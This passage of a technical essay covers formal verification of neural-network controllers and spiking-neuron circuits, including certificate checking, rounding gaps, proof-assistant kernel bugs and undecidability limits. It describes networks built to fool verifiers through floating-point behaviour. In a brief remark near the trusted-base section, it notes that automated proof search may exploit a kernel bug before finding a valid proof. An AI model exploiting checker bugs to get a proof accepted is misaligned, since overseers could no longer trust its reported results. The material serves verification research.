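|---|---|
| 0 to 29.7 | c plus the peak of the next dose is less than 30 |
| 29.7 to 30 | The next dose is less than 0.001 |
| 0 to 30 | The next dose is greater than 0 |

At a concentration of exactly 30, the next dose is greater than 0, so its peak takes the total above 30. The hypothesis ψ of the safety theorem is therefore false for this network. The excess is less than 0.00005, which could hardly matter to a patient, but the theorem applies only if ψ holds exactly. One way to make ψ true would be to add a rule to the device's ordinary software that gives no dose when the concentration is above 29.7.

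### Certificates for "no solution"

Both case studies add Marabou's answer to Rocq as an axiom. Anyone can check a solver's counterexample by running the network on it, but when a solver reports that no counterexample exists, it gives no evidence to check. Solvers are also large programs that work with rounded numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that bugs and rounding can lead solvers to wrong answers, and that an attacker can exploit this.

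Verifying Marabou itself would be close to infeasible. Instead, a version of Marabou outputs a certificate along with each "no solution", and a much simpler program checks the certificate. The idea rests on a result about linear inequalities, the Farkas lemma. Take this small system:

- 4 − x − 2y ≥ 0
- x − 1 ≥ 0
- y − 2 ≥ 0

Multiplying the last inequality by 2 and adding the other two cancels the variables and leaves −1 ≥ 0. Any solution would have to satisfy this inequality too, but it is false, so there is no solution. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 are the certificate. Checking them takes a few multiplications and additions, although finding them may take a long search.

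Multipliers for inequalities must not be negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. Equations can have multipliers of either sign. By the Farkas lemma, every system of linear equations and inequalities either has a solution or has multipliers that lead to a contradiction of this kind, so a certificate exists whenever the solver's answer is right.

ReLUs are not linear, so a certificate for a network also has to record the splits. Desmartin and colleagues use a small example network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1:

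f₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = 2f₂ − f₁

Suppose we ask whether y can reach 1.5. The loose linear facts allow x₁ = x₂ = 0, f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1, which gives y = 2. In the real network, f₂ is 0 for these inputs, so this assignment is not a counterexample, and the solver has to split on f₂.

If the second unit is inactive, f₂ = 0. Add the following lines after multiplying each by the number on its left:

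- 1 × (2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0)
- 2 × (−f₂ ≥ 0)
- 1 × (f₁ ≥ 0)
- 1 × (y − 1.5 ≥ 0)

The sum is −1.5 ≥ 0, a contradiction.

If the unit is active, f₂ = x₂ − x₁, and the certificate is a little longer:

- 1 × (2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0)
- 2 × (x₂ − x₁ − f₂ = 0)
- 1 × (f₁ − 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0)
- 4 × (x₁ ≥ 0)
- 1 × (1 − x₂ ≥ 0)
- 1 × (y − 1.5 ≥ 0)

The sum is −0.5 ≥ 0, another contradiction. Since the unit is either inactive or active, y can never reach 1.5. The full certificate is a tree with one split and two lists of multipliers. For a larger network, the tree has many splits, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

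### A checker with its own proof

Marabou already had a certificate checker written in C++. It is much shorter than the solver, but, like the solver, it uses rounded numbers, and nobody had proved it correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, which uses exact arithmetic and lets users run a program and prove theorems about the same code.

They prove that if the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree.

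At the end of a branch, if the multipliers produce a negative number on the left of "≥ 0", the linear facts have no solution. This needs only the easy direction of the Farkas lemma, which the small system above illustrates. The harder direction, that such multipliers exist whenever the facts have no solution, explains why a correct solver can produce certificates, but checking a certificate doesn't rely on it.

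At a split, any solution of the original query must also be a solution in one of the two cases. For a ReLU, proving this means showing that every unit is either inactive or active. By the induction hypothesis, neither case has a solution, so the original query has none. Most of the effort went into showing that the checker updates the right bounds in its lists and leaves the others unchanged.

The proof does not cover the extra rules about ReLUs that Marabou uses to tighten its bounds and handle larger networks. These rules don't come from the Farkas lemma. Desmartin and colleagues have programmed them in Imandra but have not proved them sound, so they switched off the corresponding part of Marabou for their tests. The tests used two sets of queries, one about a network that predicts vehicle collisions and one about a network that steers a robot.

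| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to solve a query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as the solving, and about 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the causes are exact arithmetic and plain lists, which are better suited to proofs than to fast execution. They left out the 50 certificates of 5 megabytes or more, so the averages are a poor guide to hard queries. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues note that certificates tend to be extremely large, and look for ways to shrink them.

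### Links without a proof

A complete argument for the car or the medical device has several links, and only some of them have a machine-checked proof.

| Link | Present support |
|---|---|
| The bound ψ makes the system safe | Proof in the proof assistant |
| The solver's queries match the specification | Proof in Agda about a mathematical model of Vehicle, not about the Haskell program |
| The queries have no solution | Marabou's answer, without a certificate |
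| An accepted certificate rules out solutions | Proof in Imandra, without the extra bound-tightening rules |
| The statement in the proof assistant matches the specification | Argument on paper that assumes Vehicle's type checker is correct |
| The network is still the one that Marabou checked | A stored fingerprint of the file, in Agda and Rocq only |

A translation mistake can go unnoticed because the proof assistant has no information about the network except the axiom. The Rocq file that Daggitt and colleagues print for the car appears to contain such a mistake. The specification converts a reading x to (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq version lacks the parentheses and computes x + 4/8, so a reading of 3.25 becomes 3.75 instead of about 0.906. The Agda and Imandra files have the correct formula. The Rocq axiom therefore concerns the network's behaviour on inputs that Marabou never examined, and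 Rocq cannot detect the discrepancy. A safety proof could still use the axiom, but it would be about a car whose software converts the readings incorrectly.

If someone retrains the network after verification, its file no longer matches the fingerprint, and the proof in Agda or Rocq fails until Marabou has run again. The Isabelle and Imandra versions lack this check, so an old proof would still pass with a new network. Even when the fingerprint matches, the running device may not compute exactly what the model does, because it will use rounded arithmetic.

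The most obvious repair is to connect the certificates to Vehicle, so that the proof assistant checks Marabou's answer instead of taking it as an axiom. Daggitt and colleagues plan to do this. The Isabelle proof already allows for this because it states the bound as an assumption about an unspecified controller. A user who supplies a concrete network and a proof of the bound obtains the safety theorem for that network. The thousands of weights would then be back in the proof assistant, but only as data for a checking program, so nobody would have to find a pattern in them.

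## The gap between the proved model and the real neuron or running program

A checked theorem applies to the definitions in the file, which can differ from the accompanying text. In their background section, Bahrami and colleagues describe a neuron that sums its inputs over a sliding window and sends its spike one step after the potential exceeds the threshold. The neuron they define has no window and fires in the same step that its potential reaches the threshold. For example, a neuron with threshold 1 and a potential of exactly 1 would not fire according to the description, but it does fire in the library.

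A reader can find this mismatch just by comparing two passages of the paper. Finding where the definitions differ from a living cell or a running program is harder.

### Theorems that cover nothing

A statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is impossible, so a theorem with contradictory hypotheses is provable whatever its conclusion. Rocq accepts the proof without a warning.

Suppose someone extends the positive loop to n neurons, so that each neuron excites the next and the last one excites neuron 0. When n = 1, neuron 0 is also the last neuron, so it must have a positive weight for itself. But the field `WId` in every neuron's record sets that weight to 0. Each condition is reasonable on its own, but no circuit meets both, so Rocq would accept a proof that every loop of one neuron fires forever and also a proof that no such loop ever fires.

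The delayer theorem is vacuous for neurons with a threshold above 1. It assumes w ≥ τ, and `WRange` limits w to at most 1, but the record puts no upper limit on τ, so no such neuron satisfies the hypothesis. This is harmless in itself, because a single spike can't make such a neuron fire anyway. But a user could set a threshold above 1 by mistake when converting units. The Lustre programs of De Maria and colleagues, for example, use a threshold of 105 with weights such as 20. Rocq would reject a weight of 20 but accept the threshold, so a user who rescaled only the weights would have a valid circuit to which none of the theorems about delays, loops or winners applied.

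The remedy is to give an example that proves the hypotheses can all hold together. The example has to satisfy the theorem's inequalities as well as the archetype's wiring. For the negative loop with cancelling weights, two neurons with thresholds and leak factors of 1/2 work if the inhibitory weight is −1 and the other two weights are 1. To build this circuit in Rocq, the user has to prove every field of every record, and a contradiction among the hypotheses would make one of those proofs impossible.

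Contradictory assumptions can also appear outside the theorem itself. In a Lean forum discussion of AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) mentions inconsistent variables declared before the theorem, which a person who read only the theorem would miss.

A statement with satisfiable hypotheses can still be the wrong statement. Running the definitions on cases with known answers catches many such mistakes. One test on the list 0, 0 would expose the faulty `All0` in Bahrami's thesis, and one test reading would expose the missing parentheses in the Rocq file for the car.

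Tests also help when the theorem is correct but covers too little. The blog kirancodes.me describes a compression program written in Lean, with a proof that decompressing any compressed data of less than 1 gigabyte returns the original. An AI agent then ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. According to a comment on bumbledraven's *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), these runs found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One let an attacker stall or crash the program. The theorem covers only data that the program itself has compressed, not damaged or hostile files.

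### Steps and continuous time

A real membrane leaks continuously. Between spikes, its potential p falls at a rate proportional to its size:

dp/dt = −p/T

T is the membrane's time constant. The solution is p(t + Δ) = p(t)·e^(−Δ/T), so a step of length Δ multiplies the potential by

r = e^(−Δ/T)

Yao and colleagues give the same formula. The leak factor therefore depends on the chosen step as well as on the cell. For a time constant of 20 milliseconds (ms), it takes these values:

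| Step | Leak factor | Rate of a neuron that fires at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.951 | 1,000 spikes per second |
| 5 ms | 0.779 | 200 |
| 10 ms | 0.607 | 100 |
| 20 ms | 0.368 | 50 |

A condition on r is thus also a condition on the time step. The negative loop with weights 1 and −0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 has the four-step rhythm only if r is below 0.25. For this membrane, that requires a time step longer than 27.7 ms. With a 5 ms time step, the same cell has the three-step rhythm.

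Bahrami and colleagues defend discrete time by arguing that researchers know neuronal activity only through discrete recordings, taken often enough to lose no information. This argument supports a short time step, but the step in the library also fixes the delay of every connection, so halving the step halves all the delays.

A short step also conflicts with the refractory periods of real neurons, which the library's neuron lacks. Yao and colleagues' simulation code defaults to 1 ms steps, with a first refractory period of 2 steps and a second of 5, during which the chance of firing is 8% of normal. A neuron that can't fire at two consecutive steps can't copy the input 1, 1, so the delayer theorem is false for it. It also can't produce the negative loop's pattern 0, 1, 1, 0 or fire permanently as the winner of contralateral inhibition.

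Making the time step longer than the refractory period avoids this problem but makes the arrival times of spikes less precise. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with a weight of 0.6, a threshold of 1.1 and a time constant of 20 ms, and the model uses 5 ms steps. Each input receives one spike.

| Arrival of the two spikes | Potential in continuous time | Potential in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms apart, within one step | 1.091, silent | 1.2, fires |
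| 1 ms apart, in two neighbouring steps | 1.171, fires | 1.067, silent |

The model is wrong in both cases, in opposite directions.

The order of arrival matters even more when one of the spikes is inhibitory. At the third step of the negative loop's rhythm, A receives an external spike and an inhibitory one, and the model adds their weights. The theorem assumes that the external weight alone reaches the threshold, so in continuous time A would fire if the external spike came even slightly first. The proved rhythm carries over only to loops in which the inhibitory spike arrives no later than the external one.

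Theorems that hold only if every expected spike occurs do not carry over to noisy neurons. If each expected firing in an alternating positive loop had a 1% chance of failing, the alternation would last 1,000 steps in only about 1 run in 23,000, and it would eventually stop with probability 1.

The inhibitor effect depends less on the model's simplifications. If all the weights are zero or negative, the potential never rises above 0 in continuous time either, and a refractory period can only remove spikes. The effect would fail only if noise triggered spikes without excitation. The other theorems would need new proofs about a continuous model, like the proof about the vancomycin device, and their parameter conditions would have to include delays and arrival times.

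### Exact fractions and rounded numbers

The leak factor in the library is a fraction, but e^(−Δ/T) is irrational whenever Δ/T is a nonzero fraction. The library can therefore only approximate such a membrane, though as closely as a user likes. Ordinary programs also round every result to a fixed number of binary digits, and the Rocq proofs do not describe this rounding.

In Rocq, a neuron that doesn't leak, with a weight of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, fires at the tenth spike. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, ten additions of 0.1 give 0.9999999999999999, so a program would make it fire at the eleventh.

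Rounding can also prevent a neuron from ever firing. In exact arithmetic, the slowly charging neuron (leak factor 0.9, threshold 1) fires under constant input for every weight above 0.1. With a weight of 0.10000001, it first fires at step 153. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven decimal digits, its potential climbs to about 0.99999976 and stops there because rounding removes any further increase. The simulated neuron never fires, although a theorem proves that the exact one does.

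Researchers first exploited such differences against tools that verify trained networks. These tools usually check robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a trained network that a verifier had declared robust around certain inputs and searched efficiently for nearby inputs that changed the network's answer when it ran on a computer. They also constructed networks that caused another type of verifier to give wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must model rounding exactly or cautiously.

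*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier that rounds cautiously can give correct bounds on a network's exact output, yet the deployed network's rounded output may lie outside them.

For example, adding 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0, because 16,777,217 can't be represented in that format and rounds down to 16,777,216. If the two large numbers are added first, the result is 1, which is the exact answer. A network could contain a unit that computes this sum and changes the network's output when the result is 0. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would compute 1 and miss the changed output.

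Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of arithmetic operations in the deployment environment and misbehave depending on what they detect. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that bounding the deployed network's output is computationally much harder than bounding the theoretical model's, partly because the environment may behave randomly. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a detector, so the attack matters most to someone verifying a network from a supplier they don't trust.

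### Number formats and exports in TorchLean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) makes the number format part of each theorem. A user defines a network once in Lean, and the system turns it into a graph of basic operations that can work with several kinds of numbers.

| Numbers | Main use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | Proofs about exact outputs and derivatives | Defined in Lean |
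| Intervals | Bounds on outputs | Proofs for a subset of operations |
| Real numbers rounded after each operation | Bounds on rounding error | Defined in Lean, without infinities |
| `IEEE32Exec`, a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic | Exact predictions of 32-bit results | Defined in Lean |
| Lean's built-in rounded numbers and graphics-card code | Speed | Trusted |

George and colleagues link the third and fourth rows by proving that each basic operation in `IEEE32Exec` gives the exact result rounded to 32 bits, as long as no result is infinite or undefined. A bound on rounding error in the simpler model therefore also holds in the bit-by-bit model.

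The shared graph also addresses export errors. Normally, a programmer trains a network in one system, converts it to an exchange format, and gives the converted file to a verifier. Each conversion can change a detail, such as how the network pads the edges of an image. The verifier's result may then be correct, but about a different network. TorchLean runs the same graph that the proofs describe. The sizes of the graph's arrays are part of their types, so Lean rejects many mismatches before anything runs.

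Two versions of a model generated from one source can still behave differently. Yao and colleagues generate both a PRISM model and a simulation from a single file, and write that this ensures identical behaviour. But their printed PRISM model limits the potential to between −500 and 500, while the corresponding line of the simulation has no such limit, so strong enough inhibition would make the two disagree.

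TorchLean still relies on several things that nobody has proved. George and colleagues have a proof that the translation into a graph preserves a network's meaning, but it covers only a restricted class of programs. They do not verify the code that runs on graphics cards or prove that a real processor agrees with `IEEE32Exec`, so a theorem about a deployed network has to state that agreement as an assumption. The networks of Szász and colleagues could still misbehave on a card that adds numbers in an unexpected order, but the assumption that failed would be stated in the theorem. The standard for rounded arithmetic also does not fix the results of functions such as the exponential, so different machines may give different answers.

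In one benchmark of 30 questions about networks that recognise handwritten digits, the best method inside Lean proved 6 properties, while an external solver found bounds for 13. George and colleagues call those 6 "Lean-verified", but the checks used Lean's built-in 64-bit numbers, whose operations the kernel cannot check, so the results depend on the trusted last row of the table. The bit-by-bit model would remove that dependence but would be much slower. In a search for weaknesses in a neural controller, a stage that took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary software took about 1,212 seconds with `IEEE32Exec`.

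### Archetypes as a claim about brains

Bahrami and colleagues' long-term goal is to show that every natural circuit is a composition of archetypes, and part of that goal is mathematical. Once "composition" is defined exactly, Rocq could check a proof that every `NeuroCircuit` is a composition of archetypes, or that some circuit is not. The answer would depend heavily on the definition. If a composition could add any connections between its parts, almost every circuit would qualify and the result would mean little.

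Whether the circuits in real brains fit the definition is an empirical question that a proof assistant cannot settle. Real neurons that connect to themselves do not fit the definition.

The list of seven may also be too short. Yao and colleagues include among the fundamental archetypes another circuit, in which several neurons excite the same target. It is not obvious how to build this circuit from the seven, because the only neuron among them with two excitatory inputs belongs to the positive loop, where it also excites one of its own sources. Researchers need maps of real wiring to find out which circuits are common.

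The theorems can still yield predictions. If a real circuit has the wiring and parameters that a theorem requires, the model predicts a particular pattern of spikes. If recordings show a different pattern, the theorem is still true, but the model or the measured parameters must be wrong.

Agreement with recordings is weaker evidence. Yao and colleagues write that their results on contralateral inhibition validate the realism of their model because they match observations of sensory systems, where one group of neurons reliably dominates. But the library's much simpler neurons, which have no refractory periods or randomness, also produce a winner, so observing one can't show which model is right. The intervals between the winner's spikes would be more informative, because the library's winner fires at every step, while the winner in Yao and colleagues' model has to pause after each spike.

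### The trusted base

The account so far assumes that Rocq and Lean accept only valid proofs. That depends on the axioms in the file, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, and the hardware.

Axioms are the easiest part to inspect. In Rocq, the command `Admitted` makes the system accept a lemma as an axiom, without proof. If the lemma is false, any result that depends on it may be false too. For example, the false claim about longer positive loops in Bahrami's thesis contradicts what Rocq would calculate for a loop of three, so anyone who admitted the claim could prove 0 = 1.

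The forum discussion *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* recommends the command `Print Assumptions`, which lists every axiom and admitted lemma that a theorem depends on. For the car, the list should include the unproved bound on the controller. Rute's rule of thumb is that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Kernels are small, but they have had serious bugs. Coq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0, and for much of that time people found about one a year.

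A recent bug in Rocq concerns the rule that a recursive function must call itself on a smaller argument. Rocq mishandled certain groups of functions that call each other inside another recursive function (Red Hat, 2026). It checked only whether any of them called itself. If none did, it treated certain arguments as unchanging, although an argument could grow as one function called another. Rocq could therefore accept a function that never stops, and with it a number equal to its own successor, from which any statement can be proved.

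According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703*, the bug was introduced in Coq 8.20 and fixed in Rocq 9.2.0. The neuron library runs in version 9.1.0, which has the bug. The recursive functions that Bahrami and colleagues show in print call only themselves, so they avoid the faulty case. Rechecking the library in version 9.2.0 would remove the doubt.

Lean had two kernel bugs in July 2026. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding the first, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to cheat. Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, was not affected.

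The second bug was more serious because it could also make comparator accept a false proof. Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and published it on 25 July. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan on 28 July reduced the supposed disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers released a fix within an hour.

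An independent checker offers protection because a second program is unlikely to contain the same mistake. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs, did not have the second bug. An attacker would therefore need another bug to fool both checkers, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit the second bug and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time.

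Rocq comes with a checker, `coqchk`, which rechecks compiled files and can catch problems that `Print Assumptions` misses. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes how to prove a false statement after switching off one of Rocq's safety checks, without this appearing in the list of assumptions. `coqchk` rejects the resulting file. It is not a complete safeguard, since Coq's bug list includes a bug that affects both the kernel and the checker.

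Some failures bypass the kernel's logic. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean marking a short, meaningless proof as correct because of a fault in a function that extracts parts of text strings. Similarly, the second bug in the compression program was a memory error in the C++ code that supports all running Lean programs, and no theorem about compression covered that code.

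These bugs are a minor risk for a proof about a small circuit written in good faith. People constructed the false proofs deliberately, using features that a theorem about neurons does not need. The known mistakes in the work on neurons and the car are all in definitions or statements, and a kernel without bugs would have accepted them too. The risk is greater when an automated system searches for any proof that the kernel will accept, because it may find one that exploits a bug before it finds a valid one.

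## Why the work resists automation, and what it costs

The kernel of a proof assistant checks proofs but does not find them. For many kinds of network, finding them cannot be fully automated, because mathematicians have proved that no program can correctly answer every question about the behaviour of every such network.

### Networks that can run any program

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back as inputs, can simulate any computer. Each unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function σ to the result. σ turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. All weights are rational numbers.

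A unit's output can store a string of bits as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 in the string and the digit 3 for each 1. The string 10, for example, becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. If q is the stored fraction, the network can work on the front of the string with simple arithmetic:

- The first bit is σ(4q − 2).
- Removing a first bit b gives 4q − 2b − 1.
- Adding a bit b in front gives q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.

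For q = 13/16, 4q − 2 is 5/4. σ cuts this to 1, so the first bit is 1. Removing that bit leaves 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, which represents the string 0. Two such strings can hold the memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A single network of about 1,000 units can run every program.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. A network can run a program and signal when it stops, so the same limit applies to networks. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that no procedure can decide, for every network, whether a given unit ever outputs 0 or whether the network ever settles from a given starting state. Someone may still be able to prove either fact about a particular network.

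Turing's result also limits what Rocq can prove. If Rocq had a proof for every unit that never outputs 0, a program could decide whether any given unit ever outputs 0. It would simulate the network and, between steps, check all possible proofs in order of length until it found either a 0 or a proof that there is none. No program can decide this for every network, so some units never output 0 even though Rocq has no proof of it (assuming that Rocq proves only true statements).

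### Whether the limit applies to the library's neurons

The neurons in the Rocq library send only spikes, so they cannot pass a fraction such as 13/16 to one another. *Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* (Date, Schuman and colleagues, 2021) proves that integrate-and-fire neurons can compute whatever a computer can. But the proof does not cover the library, because in the paper's model spikes carry whole numbers and there are infinitely many neurons.

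The library's definitions allow a simpler construction. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a program with only two counters can simulate any computer. Each counter holds a whole number of any size. The program can add 1 to a counter, or try to subtract 1 and go to a different line if the count is already 0. A neuron with a leak factor of 1 and a threshold of 1 can serve as a counter. An inhibitory spike of weight −1 adds to the count, and an excitatory spike of weight 1 subtracts from it.

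| Step | Operation | Potential | Count | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | add 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | subtract 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | subtract 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | subtract 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron doesn't leak, so it keeps the count for as long as necessary. At step 5 the count is already 0, and the excitatory spike brings the potential to the threshold. The output spike signals that there was nothing to subtract, and the reset returns the potential to 0.

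Other neurons, with thresholds of 1 and leak factors of 0, can represent the lines of the program, each spiking when the program reaches its line. After a subtraction, two neurons determine the next line. Each receives the current line's spike, delayed by one step, and the counter's output. The neuron with weights 1/2 and 1/2 fires if the counter fired, and the neuron with weights 1 and −1 fires if it didn't. A single external spike starts the program, and the neuron for the last line fires exactly when the program stops. So no procedure can decide, for every circuit that the library allows, whether a given neuron ever fires.

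This result has little to do with biology, because no real cell has a membrane that never leaks and a potential that can fall without limit. It also depends on a small modelling choice, which is whether the potential has a lower limit. Kwisthout and Donselaar (2020), in *On the computational power and complexity of Spiking Neural Networks*, define a similar neuron whose potential cannot fall below 0. If that neuron doesn't leak, it has only finitely many possible potentials, so it cannot count without limit. They write that their networks can still compute anything a Turing machine can, because their model is an instance of a general one for which Wolfgang Maass proved this, but an instance can have less power than the general model.

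If every neuron in the library's model leaks, the potentials stay within fixed limits, so this kind of counter is impossible. The potentials can still hold an unlimited amount of information. One example is a neuron with a leak factor of 2/3, a threshold of 1, and two inputs with weights 1/3 and 2/3. Spikes on the weaker input alone never make it fire, by the inequality for slowly charging neurons. After any sequence of those spikes, a spike on the stronger input makes the neuron fire if and only if its potential was at least 1/2.

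We can predict the response from an earlier potential by working backwards. If the last signal on the weaker input was 0, the potential one step earlier must have been at least 3/4, and if it was 1, at least 1/4. Another step back, the boundaries are 5/8 and 3/8. The denominator doubles at every step, so no boundary recurs and there are infinitely many cases to distinguish. A finite automaton has a fixed, finite number of states, so it cannot give the same responses.

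That does not make a network of leaking neurons as powerful as a computer. In *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages*, Šíma (2021) studies networks that lie between the two. They combine threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, with a few analog units, which output any fraction from 0 to 1. Simulating every computer takes more than one analog unit, and three are enough. The analog units send their fractions to other units, which the library's neurons cannot do.

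| Network | Can it simulate any computer? |
|---|---|
| Library neurons, all with leak factor 0 | No, because it has finitely many states |
| Threshold units and one analog unit | No |
| Threshold units and three analog units | Yes |
| Library neurons, some with leak factor 1 | Yes |
| Library neurons, all with leak factors strictly between 0 and 1 | These proofs do not settle it |

### Settling from every starting state

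Siegelmann and Sontag's result concerns a network that starts in one given state. In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001) study networks in which σ clips every sum to the range from −1 to 1. They prove that no procedure can decide, for every such network, whether it approaches 0 from every starting state.

A network of two units shows why the question is difficult:

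x′ = σ(−2x − 8y)

y′ = σ(x/2 + 2y)

From x = 0.1 and y = 0, the network goes to −0.2 and 0.05, and then to 0 and 0. Any starting state close enough to 0 leads to 0 in two steps. But from x = 1 and y = −1/2, the sums are 2 and −1/2. The function σ cuts the 2 to 1, so the network stays in its starting state forever, which tests with small starting values would never show.

Blondel and colleagues describe a procedure that recognises every stable network. It first checks that the network is stable near 0, where σ changes nothing. It then follows the whole range of starting states step by step until σ no longer cuts any of them. If the network is unstable, the procedure runs forever. Searching for cycles at the same time would eventually find any that exist, but it would not detect every unstable network, because they prove that some have no cycle and no resting state other than 0.

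The question becomes decidable if the weights are symmetric. The check near 0 is then sufficient, and the proof uses an energy function, as in the convergence proof for Hopfield networks, to show that every network that settles at 0 from every starting point passes the check.

The reset makes a neuron's one-step rule piecewise linear, with a jump at the threshold. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2000), in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, prove that stability is undecidable for rules of this general form, even with only two variables. Neurons are a small part of that class, so the theorem alone does not settle whether stability is decidable for them.

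All these results depend on exact values. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) studies whether systems that tolerate small disturbances ever get from one state to another. A system is robust if every state it cannot reach stays out of reach when the disturbance at each step is small enough. The question is decidable for robust systems.

The slowly charging neuron with leak factor 0.9, threshold 1 and weight 0.1 fails this test. Undisturbed, it never fires, but any constant extra input, however small, eventually makes it fire. With a weight of 0.09, the potential stays below 0.9 without disturbances, and the neuron still doesn't fire if each disturbance is smaller than 0.01.

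A decidable question can still be hard to answer. If the tolerated disturbance doesn't shrink too fast as the problem grows, a computer can answer the question with a moderate amount of memory, but may need exponential time. Blanc proves that these problems are among the hardest that can be solved with that much memory. The memory bound also assumes a rule without jumps, so it doesn't cover the neuron's reset.

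### Products of unknown parameters

Even some proofs about a few steps are hard to automate, because the rule multiplies the leak factor by the potential and both are unknown.

The proof about the negative loop has to derive s < τ from s ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and (1 + r)·s < τ. Rocq's tactic `lra` proves facts that follow from linear inequalities, so it treats the product r·s as a new unknown u, unrelated to r or s. It cannot derive s < τ from s + u < τ, because u might be negative. If the user first proves that r·s ≥ 0, `lra` can prove s < τ. The tactic `nra` tries to find such products automatically but sometimes misses the one the proof needs.

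A loop with more delayers has the condition (1 + r + … + rᵏ)·s < τ. When k is also unknown, the condition is not a single polynomial, and the proof needs induction on k.

Julia Robinson proved in 1949 that no procedure can decide every statement about the rational numbers that uses sums, products, "for all" and "there exists". Alfred Tarski found such a procedure for the real numbers. Most software for the reals uses cylindrical algebraic decomposition, whose running time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for n variables. With the seven parameters of the negative loop, that is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

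The library uses rational numbers, but Robinson's theorem is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a parameter condition usually leads to a statement that begins with "for all" and contains no "there exists". If such a statement holds for the reals, it also holds for the rationals, because every rational number is a real number.

A procedure for the reals can even find an invariant if someone supplies its general shape. Take a neuron with one input of weight w ≥ 0 and a leak factor strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose that the invariant has the form "the potential is below c", where c is unknown but positive and at most τ. The induction step works if

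w + r·c ≤ c

A suitable c exists exactly when w ≤ (1 − r)·τ, which is also the exact condition under which the neuron never fires. The procedure thus finds the invariant and the parameter condition together. For the negative loop, the invariant's shape would have to refer to every fourth time step. Undecidability implies that no general rule can determine how complicated a shape a program must try before it may give up.

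### Checking a trained network once

A trained ReLU network that runs once has no long-run behaviour to analyse, so splitting into cases always gives an answer eventually. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one in any network that has one would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

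One of those problems is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of requirements such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can represent the whole list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 0 if this requirement holds and 1 if it fails. The inputs to a network can also be fractions, so two more units compute

ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − a)

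For an input a between 0 and 1, this sum reaches 1/2 only if a is 0 or 1. A solver that determines whether every requirement can give 0 while every such sum gives 1/2 has solved 3-SAT.

Whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions is still open. The undecidability theorems do not rest on any unproved hypothesis.

Verification becomes undecidable again when a ReLU network controls a system repeatedly. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* shows this by encoding two-counter programs in a network and the system it controls. This is why a person had to find an invariant for the car and another for the medical device, while Marabou could automatically check the bound on a single use of the network.

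### Hours, lines and upkeep

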